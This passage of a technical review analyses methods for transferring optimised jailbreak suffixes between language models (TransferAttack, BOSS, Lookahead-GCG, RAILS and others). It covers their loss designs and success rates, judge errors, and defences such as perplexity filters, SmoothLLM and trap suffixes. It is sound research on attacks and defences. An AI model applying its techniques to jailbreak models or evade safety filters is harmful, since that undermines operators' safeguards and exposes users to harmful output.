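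$$\mathcal{L}(a) = \underbrace{\mathcal{L}(a)-\mathcal{L}(a^{t})}_{\text{response pattern}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{1:s}(a^{t})}_{\text{needed}} + \underbrace{\mathcal{L}_{s+1:k}(a^{t})}_{\text{token tail}}$$

If the loss is 6.0 on the target string and 0.8 on the actual reply, with 0.2 of the 0.8 coming from the first two tokens, then the response pattern accounts for 5.2 and the token tail for 0.6. Only the remaining 0.2 measures what the attacker needs, so the search mostly optimises wording and layout.

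When a reply lists steps, Llama-3 and Gemma put a blank line and bold type before the first step, while Llama-2 uses a single line break. A string that forces Llama-3 to abandon its usual layout therefore makes a change that may be unnecessary for other models.

To remove the response-pattern term, TransferAttack adds a plain instruction after the request that tells the model to begin its reply with the target string. If the model follows the instruction, its reply matches the target string. To remove the token tail, the attack computes the loss on only the first two target tokens. It also places the optimised string before the request, because two tokens were not enough to guide the search fully when the string came after it.

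Yang and colleagues optimised each string on 20 requests from HarmBench and tested it on the standard set of 200, using HarmBench's trained classifier to judge success. Each string was 100 tokens long, and each search ran for 500 steps. The table gives percentage success rates, averaged over three searches on Llama-3-8B.

| Model | GCG | Shorter loss only | Instruction only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
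| Llama-3-8B (source) | 31.5 | 25.8 | 51.0 | 85.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 2.2 | 6.0 | 4.7 | 21.0 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.3 | 1.2 | 4.5 | 10.7 |
| Qwen2-7B | 31.5 | 24.8 | 87.8 | 87.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 24.0 | 20.3 | 54.0 | 58.8 |
| Vicuna-7B | 17.8 | 10.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 46.8 | 35.0 | 63.2 | 72.2 |
| GPT-4 | 5.8 | 1.3 | 10.7 | 13.5 |
| Average of the seven targets | 18.4 | 14.1 | 44.8 | 50.3 |

The instruction alone accounts for 26.4 points of the 31.9-point rise in average transfer. With Llama-2 as the source model, it accounts for nearly all of the rise, taking the average from 20.5% to 49.3%, compared with 49.9% for both changes together.

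A model might obey the instruction without any optimised string, but the paper's tables don't include that test. The spread in success rates between searches suggests that some targets did. In the instruction-only setting, the standard deviation across searches was 25.3 points on Llama-3, the source model, but 2.1 on Qwen2 and 3.1 on Vicuna. If the strings had caused the successes on Qwen2 and Vicuna, the rates there would probably have varied more. In the UltraBreak tests, such an instruction often succeeded without an optimised image on LLaVA-1.6 but seldom on the other models.

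The evidence for the shorter loss is cleaner because the last two columns of the table share the same instruction. On Llama-2, shortening the loss raised transfer from 4.7% to 21.0%, although both figures have standard deviations of about 8 points. On Qwen2 and Vicuna it made no difference. It also added almost nothing to average transfer when Llama-2 was the source. Yang and colleagues suggest this may be because Llama-2 already tends to produce the layout in the target string.

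### BOSS: several short searches

TransferAttack changes what the search optimises but still updates one suffix for the whole run. *Breadth Beats Depth* (Xiao, Wei and colleagues, 2026) instead divides the same number of steps among several searches. Its method, breadth-oriented suffix search (BOSS), can use GCG, I-GCG or GJO for the individual searches.

They identify two weaknesses in existing attacks. A search that follows only the best suffix at each step can miss better suffixes elsewhere. Averaging the loss over the training requests can also misdirect the search, because the loss on a request stays above zero after the attack succeeds on it. The search can then keep lowering the loss on easy requests while making no progress on the hard ones.

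BOSS therefore also measures the average loss on the hardest requests. For a suffix z, let H(z) be the half of the training requests with the highest losses, and let ℓ(x, z) be the loss on request x:

$$L_{\text{hard}}(z) = \frac{1}{|H(z)|}\sum_{x \in H(z)} \ell(x, z)$$

With invented losses for two suffixes, the two averages favour different ones.

| | Suffix A | Suffix B |
|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 0.1 | 1.2 |
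| Request 2 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Request 3 | 0.1 | 1.4 |
| Request 4 | 4.5 | 1.5 |
| Average of all four | 1.20 | 1.35 |
| Average of the two highest | 2.30 | 1.45 |

The ordinary average favours A, which has made no progress on the fourth request, while the hard-request average favours B.

BOSS starts with ten searches of 30 steps each. It picks four of the resulting suffixes, continues each for 50 steps, and chooses the final suffix from all 14 results. The total is 10 × 30 + 4 × 50 = 500 steps, the same as the single long search it is compared with.

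At both selection steps, BOSS first excludes suffixes that bring too few requests below a loss threshold. In the example, A would bring three requests below a threshold of 2, and B would bring all four. BOSS then ranks the remaining suffixes by a weighted sum of the ordinary average and the hard-request average, after rescaling both to a common range. All these measurements come from the source model, so the attacker doesn't need to query the target.

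Xiao and colleagues used HarmBench's 20 training and 200 test requests and the same judge as the TransferAttack tests. The source model was Llama-2-7B-Chat, the optimised strings were 20 tokens long, and each result is an average over three runs. The last two columns show average success rates across seven target models.

| Search | Source, original | Source, with BOSS | Targets, original | Targets, with BOSS |
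|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 43.7% | 78.7% | 52.5% | 69.7% |
| I-GCG | 29.8% | 66.8% | 52.7% | 69.3% |
| GJO | 64.3% | 82.7% | 59.1% | 71.6% |

BOSS improved average transfer for all three searches, but the gains varied by target. With GCG, the rate rose from 43.3% to 80.5% on GPT-3.5, but only from 73.8% to 75.0% on Vicuna and from 5.8% to 7.2% on Gemma. The suffixes also became much stronger on the source model, so the higher transfer may largely reflect stronger attacks.

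Most of the gain seems to come from choosing the final suffix well, rather than from the breadth emphasised in the paper's title. Average transfer was 57.0% when BOSS used the new selection rule only to decide which four GCG suffixes to continue, and 66.6% when it used the rule only for the final choice. The paper's main comparison lacks a version that runs all the short searches but makes both choices by ordinary loss, which would isolate the effect of breadth. Extra searches still matter because they supply the suffixes to choose from. With the total fixed at 500 steps, transfer was generally better with several starting searches than with one and often peaked at around ten. Xiao and colleagues cite these results, which were measured on the target models, to support using ten, so the main results may be slightly optimistic.

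BOSS also cut the time for GCG from 471 minutes to 195. Both searches made 500 updates with 128 copies each, so the saving didn't come from making fewer updates.

The paper's seven target rates for GJO with BOSS average 73.5%, not the published 71.6%, and those for I-GCG without BOSS average 54.6%, not 52.7%. In a second experiment, with Yi-1.5-9B as the source, BOSS raised GCG's average transfer from 43.1% to 63.4%, but the table's caption describes all its standard deviations as placeholders. The errors in the averages are too small to explain the main gains, but differences of a few points deserve little weight.

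### A partial check on TransferAttack

The BOSS experiments also help show what TransferAttack's instruction contributes. Their prompt template has the same structure, with the optimised string first, then the request, then an instruction to begin the response with the target string. The template isn't described as specific to GJO, so the GCG baseline probably included the instruction too.

The table compares the two papers' success rates, in per cent, on the five target models they share. Llama-2-7B-Chat was the source model in both.

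| Target | GCG, Yang and colleagues | GCG, Xiao and colleagues | GJO, Yang and colleagues | GJO, Xiao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-7B | 25.3 | 72.2 | 81.8 | 80.2 |
| Vicuna-7B | 18.7 | 73.8 | 82.3 | 78.5 |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 32.3 | 49.8 | 67.0 | 66.3 |
| Gemma-7B | 1.0 | 5.8 | 15.8 | 13.2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 57.3 | 43.3 | 80.2 | 63.2 |
| Average | 26.9 | 49.0 | 65.4 | 60.3 |

The two groups' results for GJO differ by less than 4 points on the four open models, so a second group has largely reproduced TransferAttack's transfer to those models. The groups' results for GCG differ by as much as 55 points. GJO's average advantage over GCG is 38.5 points in the original paper and 11.3 in the later one.

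If both attacks in the later paper used the instruction, the remaining 11.3 points are a better estimate of what the shorter loss adds. The strings were also 100 tokens long in one paper and 20 in the other, so the template may not explain the whole change.

### Lookahead-GCG: momentum across several source models

TransferAttack and BOSS each search on one source model. *Lookahead-GCG*, an ICML 2026 paper, returns to training on several. It argues that researchers largely abandoned this approach because ordinary optimisers gained little from it. Gradients from different models often conflict, which makes the search unstable. The proposed remedy combines Nesterov momentum with a running average kept in embedding space and a new starting point.

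As in the image attack NI-FGSM, Nesterov momentum uses the gradient at the point where the accumulated movement would take the search. If x is the position, v the accumulated movement, μ the decay factor and η the step size, the standard form is

$$v_{t+1} = \mu v_t - \eta \nabla L(x_t + \mu v_t), \qquad x_{t+1} = x_t + v_{t+1}$$

Suppose the loss is x²/2, which has its minimum at 0 and a gradient of x. Let x = 1, v = −3, and μ = η = 0.5. The old movement alone would change x by −1.5, giving a look-ahead point of −0.5. Ordinary momentum uses the gradient at the current position, which is 1, so it moves by −1.5 − 0.5 = −2 and ends at −1, well past the minimum. Nesterov's method uses the gradient at the look-ahead point, which is −0.5. Because this gradient has the opposite sign, it reduces the movement to −1.5 + 0.25 = −1.25, and the search ends at −0.25.

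In a suffix search, the look-ahead point usually doesn't match the embedding of any real token, but an attacker who has the model's weights can still compute a gradient there. This is probably why Lookahead-GCG keeps its momentum in embedding space.

Moving the average into embedding space would not by itself change the shortlists in MAC, the method by Zhang and Wei that averages one gradient entry for every token in the vocabulary. If W is the table of embeddings and h_t the embedding gradient at step t, the token gradient is W h_t. For any set of weights c_t,

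$$\sum_t c_t\, W h_t = W \sum_t c_t\, h_t$$

Each token therefore gets the same score whether the attack averages the gradients before or after multiplying by W, unless it also rescales them. In this respect, Lookahead-GCG adds only the gradient at the look-ahead point to MAC.

Using several source models adds a complication. Each has its own embedding table, so a direction in Llama's embedding space has no particular meaning in Qwen's. The attack would need a separate running average for each model, or a way to combine them through the tokens the models share.

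Momentum can also help only with conflicts between models that change from step to step. If two models disagree about a token at one step and agree at the next, averaging the gradients over time can reduce the noise. If one model always favours a token that the other always penalises, every gradient contains the same disagreement, and averaging does not remove it.

The third component is a "maximally distant" initialisation, which the paper describes as a universally beneficial starting point. This appears to differ from easy-to-hard initialisation, which starts from a suffix that already works. The conference page has only an abstract and a lay summary, and neither defines the distance. It could be measured between tokens, embeddings or activations, for example along the refusal direction.

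*Lookahead-GCG* reports average success rates of 50.37% on open models and 34.03% on closed ones, both higher than those of GCG and TransferAttack in the same tests. It attributes 11.78 points to multi-model optimisation. That figure seems to measure the gain from adding source models to the finished method, so it doesn't show whether momentum or the starting point made those models useful, and the abstract gives no separate results for either.

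Separating the effects of the new start and Nesterov momentum would take at least four versions of the attack, all using the same source models. In the invented results below, the new start adds 1 point without Nesterov momentum and 9 points with it.

| | Ordinary start | Maximally distant start |
|---|---|---|
| Without momentum | 38% | 39% |
| With Nesterov momentum | 41% | 50% |

Results like these would support the paper's claim that the new start takes advantage of Nesterov momentum. If the 9-point gain appeared in both rows, the new start would help even without momentum. Testing a version with MAC's ordinary momentum would also show whether the look-ahead step matters. Without such tests, the reported success rates are evidence for the combined method, not for momentum alone.

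### RIGJ: natural gradients

RIGJ, a method from the 2026 ACL conference on computational linguistics, changes how the search measures the size of a step. An ordinary gradient treats two changes as equally large if they move the input by the same distance. A natural gradient compares them by how much they change the model's output probabilities. The standard formula multiplies the gradient by the inverse of a matrix F, which records how sensitive those probabilities are to each direction:

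$$\tilde{\nabla} L = F^{-1} \nabla L$$

If the ordinary gradient is (1, 1) and F is diagonal with entries 4 and 1, the natural gradient is (0.25, 1), so the search moves less in the direction that affects the outputs more. In principle, the search then depends less on how one model scales its embeddings, which might help transfer. The reported gain is 14.9 points.

### RAILS: transfer without gradients

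RAILS, the attack in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors* (Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard, 2026), needs only the output scores of the source models. It doesn't use their gradients, which momentum and natural-gradient methods both try to make better use of. At each step, RAILS makes 1,024 random token swaps, measures the loss of each result and continues from the best.

The main advantage for transfer is that the source models no longer have to share a tokeniser, as they do for GCG. RAILS can turn each candidate into ordinary text and let every model tokenise it separately. If y is the target string and w_j the weight on source model j, the combined loss is

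$$L(s) = \sum_j w_j\, L_j\big(\mathrm{tokenise}_j(s),\ y\big)$$

The weights change during the search to give priority to models that the attack has not yet broken.

RAILS also adds a loss on each model that compares the target tokens, in order, with the tokens the model would generate. After the first mismatch, every later token receives a fixed penalty of 100. For a three-token target, a mismatch on the first token adds two penalties and a mismatch on the second adds one. A token with a probability of 1% ordinarily has a loss of only 4.6, so this loss strongly favours getting the early tokens right first. RAILS gives the new loss a weight of 0.9 and the usual token-forcing loss a weight of 0.1.

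Low-loss suffixes often fail, so the last stage of RAILS tests candidates on the source models. RAILS records every candidate it measures, 614,400 in a 600-step search, and selects the 50 with the lowest loss and 50 others from randomly chosen steps. A classifier checks the source models' full replies to all 100, and RAILS sends up to 20 successful strings to the target. Including candidates from different steps raised success at the checking stage from about 78% to 86%, probably because the lowest-loss suffixes were often nearly identical.

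In a white-box test on Llama-2-7B, GCG's gradient added little when the search could make many loss measurements. Nurlanov and colleagues gave RAILS and GCG 250,000 measurements each and the same suffix length. Without its special loss and selection stage, RAILS succeeded on 42 ± 4% of requests, compared with 45 ± 5% for GCG. Full RAILS reached 80 ± 2%. Removing only the special loss lowered this to 77 ± 1%, so most of the improvement came from the selection stage, which records and checks many candidates.

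This result limits how much momentum can help, because in MAC momentum can only improve the shortlist of swaps, and here random swaps did almost as well as GCG's shortlists. Better shortlists help more when the search measures few candidates, as in the experiments with LSGM and LILA.

### Do more source models help?

The RAILS transfer tests used three closed models. The table gives success rates in per cent for several sets of source models, along with the published rates for GCG-Transfer, the multi-model version of GCG.

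| Source models | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 | 68.3 | 14.6 | 31.7 |
| Llama-2 and Vicuna | 70.7 | 12.2 | 34.1 |
| Llama-2 and Qwen | 78.0 | 14.6 | 46.3 |
| Llama-2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9 | 12.2 | 51.2 |
| Llama-3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0 | 22.0 | 41.5 |
| GCG-Transfer | 53.5 | 19.5 | 12.5 |

The rates for RAILS all correspond to whole numbers out of 41, so it was probably tested on 41 requests. Adding Vicuna, which uses the same tokeniser as Llama-2, changed each result by one request. Adding Qwen, which uses a different tokeniser, led to four more successful requests on GPT-3.5 and six more on Gemini, but no more on GPT-4.

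Nurlanov and colleagues conclude that different tokenisers are the main cause of the better transfer. But Qwen also comes from another developer and was trained differently, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of its tokeniser. The paper also reports that suffixes built on several models kept 84.0% of their tokens when another model tokenised them, compared with 81.1% for suffixes built on one model. That difference seems too small to explain much of the improvement.

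RAILS uses no momentum, yet extra source models improved its transfer to all three targets, which complicates the explanation behind Lookahead-GCG. On GPT-4, the rate rose from 14.6% with Llama-3 alone to 22.0% with Llama-3, Vicuna and Qwen, a gain of three requests. Earlier multi-model attacks may therefore have transferred poorly partly because their source models were similar. The GCG-Transfer method in HarmBench, for example, used two sizes each of Llama-2 and Vicuna, according to *"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* (2024).

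The comparison with GCG-Transfer is also uneven, because GCG-Transfer optimises one suffix for many requests, while RAILS runs a separate search for each request and can try 20 strings. If each string had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one of 20 would succeed 83% of the time. Strings from the same search are unlikely to be independent, so the true rate per string could be much higher. In the white-box test, sending only one string lowered success from 80% to 78%, but RAILS had already checked that string on the same model. The paper gives no single-string results for the closed targets, where RAILS can't check strings in advance.

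The evidence on suffix length also conflicts. In the RAILS tests, suffixes of 40 to 60 tokens worked best on Llama-2, while those of 5 to 20 tokens transferred better to GPT-3.5 and Gemini, which suggests that long suffixes overfit. Yang and colleagues found that 100 tokens worked better than 20 or 50, possibly because each of their strings had to work on many requests rather than one.

### Why the headline numbers cannot be ranked

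The published success rates seem to put RAILS and BOSS first, but each number answers a different question.

| Attack | Source models | Targets | Strings per request | Headline ASR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TransferAttack | Llama-3-8B | Five open and two closed, averaged | 1 | 50.3% |
| GJO with BOSS | Llama-2-7B | Five open and two closed, averaged | 1 | 71.6% |
| RAILS | The best set for each target | Three closed, separately | Up to 20 | 82.9%, 22.0% and 51.2% |
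| Lookahead-GCG | Several | Open and closed, averaged separately | Not in the abstract | 50.37% and 34.03% |

RIGJ's 14.9 points are a gain over another attack, so they can't go in the last column.

The 50.3% for TransferAttack and the 50.37% for Lookahead-GCG aren't directly comparable, because only the first includes closed models. Calculated separately, TransferAttack's published averages are 53.2% on open models and 42.9% on closed ones. Each is higher than Lookahead-GCG's average for the same type of model, even though Lookahead-GCG did better when both attacks were run on the same test. The models, requests or settings must therefore have differed between the papers.

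An average success rate also depends heavily on the target models. TransferAttack's success rate was 76.7% across Qwen2, Yi, Vicuna and GPT-3.5, and 15.1% across Llama-2, Gemma and GPT-4. BOSS's targets include Mistral and a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash instead of GPT-4 and one of the Llama models, so a high average is easier to reach.

The headline row for RAILS combines results from different attacks. Its rates for GPT-3.5 and Gemini come from the source set with Llama-2, and its rate for GPT-4 comes from the source set with Llama-3. An attacker who used the Llama-2 set throughout would have succeeded on 12.2% of requests to GPT-4, below the 19.5% for GCG-Transfer. Choosing the best source set for each target requires results from that target, which an attacker wouldn't have before the first attempt.

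Even two results on the same closed model can be hard to compare. TransferAttack and RAILS both attacked the November 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. TransferAttack, with Llama-2 as the source, used one string for all 200 requests and succeeded on 16.7% of them. The best RAILS set, with up to 20 strings per request, succeeded on nine of 41 requests (22.0%). The gap could be chance, because the RAILS rate has a standard error of about 6.5 points. TransferAttack might also have done better with 20 attempts per request.

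The published results for TransferAttack, BOSS and RAILS also lack a no-attack baseline, so it isn't clear how many requests each target would have answered without the optimised string. For TransferAttack and BOSS, the more useful baseline would keep the instruction and remove only that string.

The BOSS paper comes closest to a controlled ranking, because it tests GCG, I-GCG and GJO on the same requests and targets with the same judge. None of the three uses momentum.

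## Whether transfer holds on defended and recent models, 2024–2026

The highest published transfer rates were measured on models without extra defences, using automated judges to score the replies. Judges make mistakes, and operators can add filters or retrain their models, so an attacker may gain much less from a transferred suffix in practice.

### What judges count as a success

*"Not Aligned" is Not "Malicious"* describes four kinds of harmless or useless reply that a keyword judge can count as successful attacks because it checks only for refusal phrases. A reply may argue against the request, drift to another subject, give wrong instructions or make no sense. Garbled suffixes like GCG's can produce nonsensical replies.

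Human experts reviewed 200 replies for the study and considered 90 of them harmful. The table compares three judges with the experts.

| Judge | Counted as successes | Of those, harmful | Harmful replies missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword judge | 95 | 40 | 50 |
| HarmBench classifier | 110 | 70 | 20 |
| BABYBLUE | 79 | 68 | 22 |

BABYBLUE, the study's own judge, adds checks to the HarmBench classifier, such as comparing replies with experts' reference answers and running any code in a sandbox. The keyword judge's total of 95 is close to the experts' 90, but the judge was wrong about more than half of the replies. Its false positives and false negatives roughly cancelled out, which may not happen with another attack or model.

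The test favours BABYBLUE because half of the replies came from requests that the researchers had built to expose such errors. BABYBLUE also rejects answers that attempt to fulfil the request but are factually wrong. That makes sense for measuring real-world harm, but a wrong answer can still show that safety training failed.

The next table gives percentage success rates on the added requests. Each cell shows the rate for plain requests, then the rate for the many-request version of GCG.

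| Model | Keyword judge | HarmBench classifier | BABYBLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 2 → 51 | 0 → 28 | 0 → 9 |
| Vicuna-7B | 34 → 77 | 12 → 58 | 10 → 27 |
| Mistral-7B | 36 → 70 | 15 → 57 | 15 → 31 |

A stricter judge can make an attack look weaker or stronger. Switching from the keyword judge to the stricter classifier reduced GCG's gain over plain requests from 49 points to 28 on Llama-2, but increased it from 34 points to 42 on Mistral. The gain rose on Mistral because the keyword judge had overstated the success rate of plain requests by more than it overstated GCG's.

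The choice of judge can also change which attack looks best. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, had people score 1,361 replies on a scale from 0 to 1. The keyword judge's scores averaged 0.484 above the human scores, and the HarmBench classifier's averaged 0.013 above. Across 17 jailbreaks, the keyword judge's ranking had a correlation of −0.39 with the human ranking, compared with 0.82 for the classifier's.

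Souly and colleagues found that jailbreaks that get past safety training tend to make the model less capable, which helps explain the empty answers. The loss of capability may be smaller for optimised suffixes. Najmuldeen and Mousavi added GCG suffixes to the questions in six multiple-choice tests. Average accuracy fell by 4.4 points on Llama-2-7B, mostly because of one test, and by 0.9 points on Llama-3-8B. However, a model that can still pick the right option may be unable to write a coherent answer.

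More recent judges do better. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six of them on 400 human-labelled replies, some from GCG attacks. The best, JADES, splits a request into weighted sub-questions and scores the answer to each. Its verdicts matched the human labels on 92.3% of replies, and it wrongly counted 5.8% of the failed attacks as successes. The StrongREJECT instructions reached 89.5% agreement and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%.

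The second test used 330 replies that were not outright refusals. The JailbreakBench judge, a language model that gives a single yes-or-no verdict, classified 85.5% of them correctly, but over a third of the replies it accepted were failed attacks. Only 73 attacks had succeeded, so rejecting every reply would have given 78% accuracy. JADES also came first in this test, which matters because the paper that introduced JADES also introduced the first set of replies, so the two may share assumptions about what counts as success.

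Even a fairly accurate judge can distort a comparison. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, write the expected ASR in terms of the true success rate α, the share of real successes that the judge accepts (TPR) and the share of failures that it accepts (FPR):

$$\mathbb{E}(\mathrm{ASR}) = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot\alpha + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-\alpha)$$

In their example, attacks succeed half the time on each of two models, and the judge classifies 80% of the replies from each correctly. The measured success rates are nevertheless 46% for one model and 60% for the other, because the judge accepts 76% of successes and 16% of failures on the first, but 90% and 30% on the second. The measured rates of two attacks on the same model could differ in the same way if one produced more confused replies.

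### How baselines and selection can create a gain

Suppose a judge counts 20 of a target model's replies to 100 plain requests as successes. Researchers then build ten suffixes on a source model, try each on the same 100 requests and report the best result. Suppose also that every suffix has an underlying success rate of 26%, so their scores differ only by chance.

If the outcomes are independent, each score has a standard deviation of √(0.26 × 0.74 / 100), or about 4.4 percentage points. The best of ten scores is then typically about 33%, roughly 1.5 standard deviations above the 26% average.

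| Source of the reported rate | Points | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Plain requests | 20 | 20% |
| Effect of a typical suffix | 6 | 26% |
| Choosing the best of ten | 7 | 33% |

The suffix accounts for only 6 of the 33 points. If the researchers built just one suffix with an older attack, and its underlying rate was also 26%, the new attack would seem about 7 points better even though the two were equally good. Testing the chosen suffix on new requests would remove this advantage.

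Judge error could explain the other 6 points. If the model truly complies with 12.5% of plain requests, and the judge accepts 90% of successes and 10% of failures, the formula gives the 20% baseline. If the suffix causes no additional compliance but makes the model's responses more confused, so that the judge accepts 17% of failures, the measured rate rises to 26%. An error of 6 points would be larger than Zhang and Wei's transfer gains from momentum, which were 1 point on Vicuna and about 5 on Mistral.

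Repeated attempts can have an even larger effect. Chouldechova and colleagues sent 160 plain requests to Llama-2-7B-Chat 50 times each, at a temperature of 2.0, which makes unlikely tokens much more common. For 83% of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success. An earlier benchmark had reported 31% for the same requests with one reply each, and 88% for its strongest jailbreak, which had about 50 attempts. The judges differed, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Many of the requests were mild. Of the ten about political activities, Chouldechova and colleagues considered only one a clear violation of the policy it was meant to test.

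In a related experiment, higher temperatures hardly changed the average success rate of a single reply, except at the highest settings, but greatly increased the chance of at least one success in 49 tries. This can happen when successes spread across more requests. If 20 of 100 requests always succeed and the rest never do, the average is 20% and extra tries add nothing. If every request succeeds 20% of the time, the average is the same, but almost all of them will succeed at least once in 49 tries.

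### Perplexity filters and random perturbation

For a prompt of n tokens, a perplexity filter calculates

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(x_i \mid x_{1:i-1})\right)$$

A prompt whose tokens each have a probability of 1/20 has a perplexity of 20, and one whose tokens each have a probability of 1/5,000 has a perplexity of 5,000. A filter with a threshold of 1,000 would accept the first prompt and reject the second.

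SmoothLLM relies on optimised strings being fragile. It makes several copies of a prompt, changes random characters in each and combines the model's responses. Suppose it uses ten copies and a jailbreak must work on at least six. If the jailbreak has a 20% chance of working on each altered copy, the attack succeeds 0.6% of the time. If the chance is 80%, as it might be for a robust, readable prompt, the attack succeeds 97% of the time.

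Du, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *TrapSuffix*, tested both defences on 100 requests. They optimised the attacks directly on each model, so all the results are white-box, including those for TransferAttack, the method by Yang and colleagues. The AutoDAN attack evolves prompts with a genetic algorithm. The figures are success rates in per cent.

| Attack | Model | No defence | Perplexity filter | SmoothLLM |
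|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Qwen-2.5-7B | 28 | 4 | 10 |
| GCG | Llama-3-8B | 7 | 3 | 1 |
| GCG | Vicuna-13B | 71 | 9 | 2 |
| TransferAttack | Qwen-2.5-7B | 89 | 83 | 25 |
| TransferAttack | Llama-3-8B | 38 | 31 | 8 |
| TransferAttack | Vicuna-13B | 81 | 1 | 18 |
| AutoDAN | Qwen-2.5-7B | 61 | 61 | 60 |
| AutoDAN | Llama-3-8B | 29 | 29 | 7 |
| AutoDAN | Vicuna-13B | 49 | 49 | 46 |

Both defences stopped most GCG attacks. The filter's effect on TransferAttack ranged from almost none on Qwen to nearly complete protection on Vicuna. TransferAttack reuses one string for many requests, so each result may depend on whether that string crossed the filter's threshold. The same may be true of MAC's apparent advantage under a perplexity filter.

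The filter stopped none of the AutoDAN attacks, and SmoothLLM stopped few of them on Qwen or Vicuna. Derya and Sunar (2026) note in *Revisiting JBShield* that both defences rely on known attacks looking unnatural, which fluent text doesn't. SmoothLLM also added an average delay of 39 seconds in Du and colleagues' tests, versus less than 0.1 seconds for the filter. SM-GCG, which favours suffixes that survive small changes to the prompt, would be a harder test for SmoothLLM than plain GCG.

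### Adversarial training

Instead of filtering prompts, a developer can train the model to resist attacks. If θ stands for the model's weights and L for the token-forcing loss, adversarial training on N harmful requests aims for

$$\max_{\theta}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \min_{s} L_{\theta}(q_i, s)$$

The inner search looks for the suffix that best forces the target string. The outer search changes the model's weights to raise the target string's loss with that suffix. The developer also has to train the model on ordinary tasks, because otherwise training could lower the risk by making the model refuse everything.

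Adversarial training with GCG takes a lot of computation because the developer has to search for attack suffixes during training. A standard GCG run uses 256,000 loss measurements, so attacking 1,000 training requests once would take 256 million, and the developer would have to repeat the attacks as the weights changed. Weaker attacks need less computation but may leave the model exposed to stronger ones. Momentum is meant to speed up the suffix search, which would help defenders too.

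Du and colleagues add that this kind of training cannot cover every unforeseen attack. The 2017 ensemble attacks with momentum had already shown a similar limit in adversarially trained image classifiers.

### Trap suffixes

Du and colleagues' defence, TrapSuffix, is designed to mislead the attacker's search. The developer chooses 100 rare strings as traps and fine-tunes the model so that attacks tend to drift towards them. The fine-tuning uses low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the original weights unchanged and adds a small trainable adjustment.

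Training starts with random suffixes. For each suffix s, the defence makes a copy s′ with a trap inserted and applies this penalty:

$$\mathcal{L}_1 = \max\left(0,\ L(s') - L(s) + 0.42\right)$$

Suppose the token-forcing loss is 3.0 for the random suffix and 2.9 for the copy. The penalty is then 2.9 − 3.0 + 0.42 = 0.32. It disappears once the copy's loss is at least 0.42 lower than the random suffix's, and the trap then looks like progress to the attacker.

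A second penalty keeps the loss on trap suffixes from falling far enough for the attack to succeed. A third gives traps favourable gradient entries so they reach GCG's shortlists. The last trains the model to answer trap suffixes with harmless replies that aren't refusals, which can make an attack that uses a keyword judge stop too early.

The third penalty could affect momentum in particular. If traps have favourable gradient entries at every step, momentum's running average will also favour them, so MAC may be at least as vulnerable to traps as GCG. Du and colleagues tested five attacks, but not MAC.

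The paper reports an average success rate of 0.01 (1%) across all attacks and models, although its abstract gives the figure as below 0.01%. The figure excludes successful jailbreaks whose prompts contained a trap, because the defence counts these as traced. Of the 124 attacks that produced harmful replies, 109 were traceable.

The published success rate for TransferAttack is 0% on all three models, but 91 attacks succeeded, and the defence traced all of them. If that count covers the 300 attempts in the main test, the defence reduced the actual success rate from 69% to 30%. Tracing may help an operator find the attacker, but the model has still given the harmful reply.

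Blocking every traced prompt could also block ordinary ones. Du and colleagues set the tracing threshold to zero, so a single trap token is enough to trace a prompt. They describe choosing this threshold from ordinary text, for example at the 80th percentile, which means up to a fifth of ordinary prompts could contain a trap token.

### Transfer to the adapted model

Du and colleagues also optimised TransferAttack strings on the original version of each model and tried them on the adapted version. The success rate fell to zero on all three adapted models. These strings came from models that had never learned the traps, so tracing probably explains little of the drop.

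The result is surprising if transfer depends only on similarity between models. An adapted model keeps all its original weights, and Gupta and colleagues found that soft prompts often worked across fine-tuned versions of the same Llama model. Evidently, a small change can stop an optimised string from working while leaving most of the model's abilities intact, since the adapted models scored 0.7 to 4.2 points lower than the originals on MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

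Ordinary fine-tuning, rather than the traps, may have stopped the strings from working. The paper doesn't compare the defence with an adapter trained without any of the trap penalties. When Du and colleagues removed the penalties one or two at a time, GCG still succeeded on none of 25 requests, compared with 16% without the defence, so these tests don't show that the protection depends on any particular penalty.

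Some strings optimised on an adapted model kept a limited effect on the original. Du and colleagues describe transfer as near zero in both directions, but they also report that strings from an adapted model failed on that same model. The second finding depends on tracing, since TransferAttack did produce harmful replies on the adapted model.

Protecting one model does not reliably protect others. Attack strings built on the original Qwen model succeeded on 25% of requests to Yi-1.5-9B, while those built on the adapted version succeeded on 51%. With Llama-3 as the source, the success rate on Yi fell from 47% for the original to 11% for the adapted version.

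### Testing defences against tailored attacks

A defence can stop every existing attack because none was designed to evade it. Derya and Sunar studied a detector whose developers had reported that it cut the success rate of GCG-based attacks on Llama-3-8B to 0%. An attack designed with knowledge of the detector had an average success rate of 46.2%. A new defence should therefore be tested against attackers who know how it works and can change what they optimise.

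When Du and colleagues tested informed attackers, GCG attacks that avoided every trap still had a 0% success rate on Qwen, even with 4,000 steps. But the test used only 25 requests and a weak attack. GCG had reached 28% on the undefended model, compared with 89% for TransferAttack, so an informed version of TransferAttack would be a more demanding test.

Such tests usually give the attacker full access to the model and the defence. An attacker with only a transferred suffix knows less, so the results are closer to a worst case than to a prediction of how well suffixes transfer. They are still relevant to transfer because an attacker can add a published defence to an open source model and optimise suffixes against both.

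### Results on newer closed models

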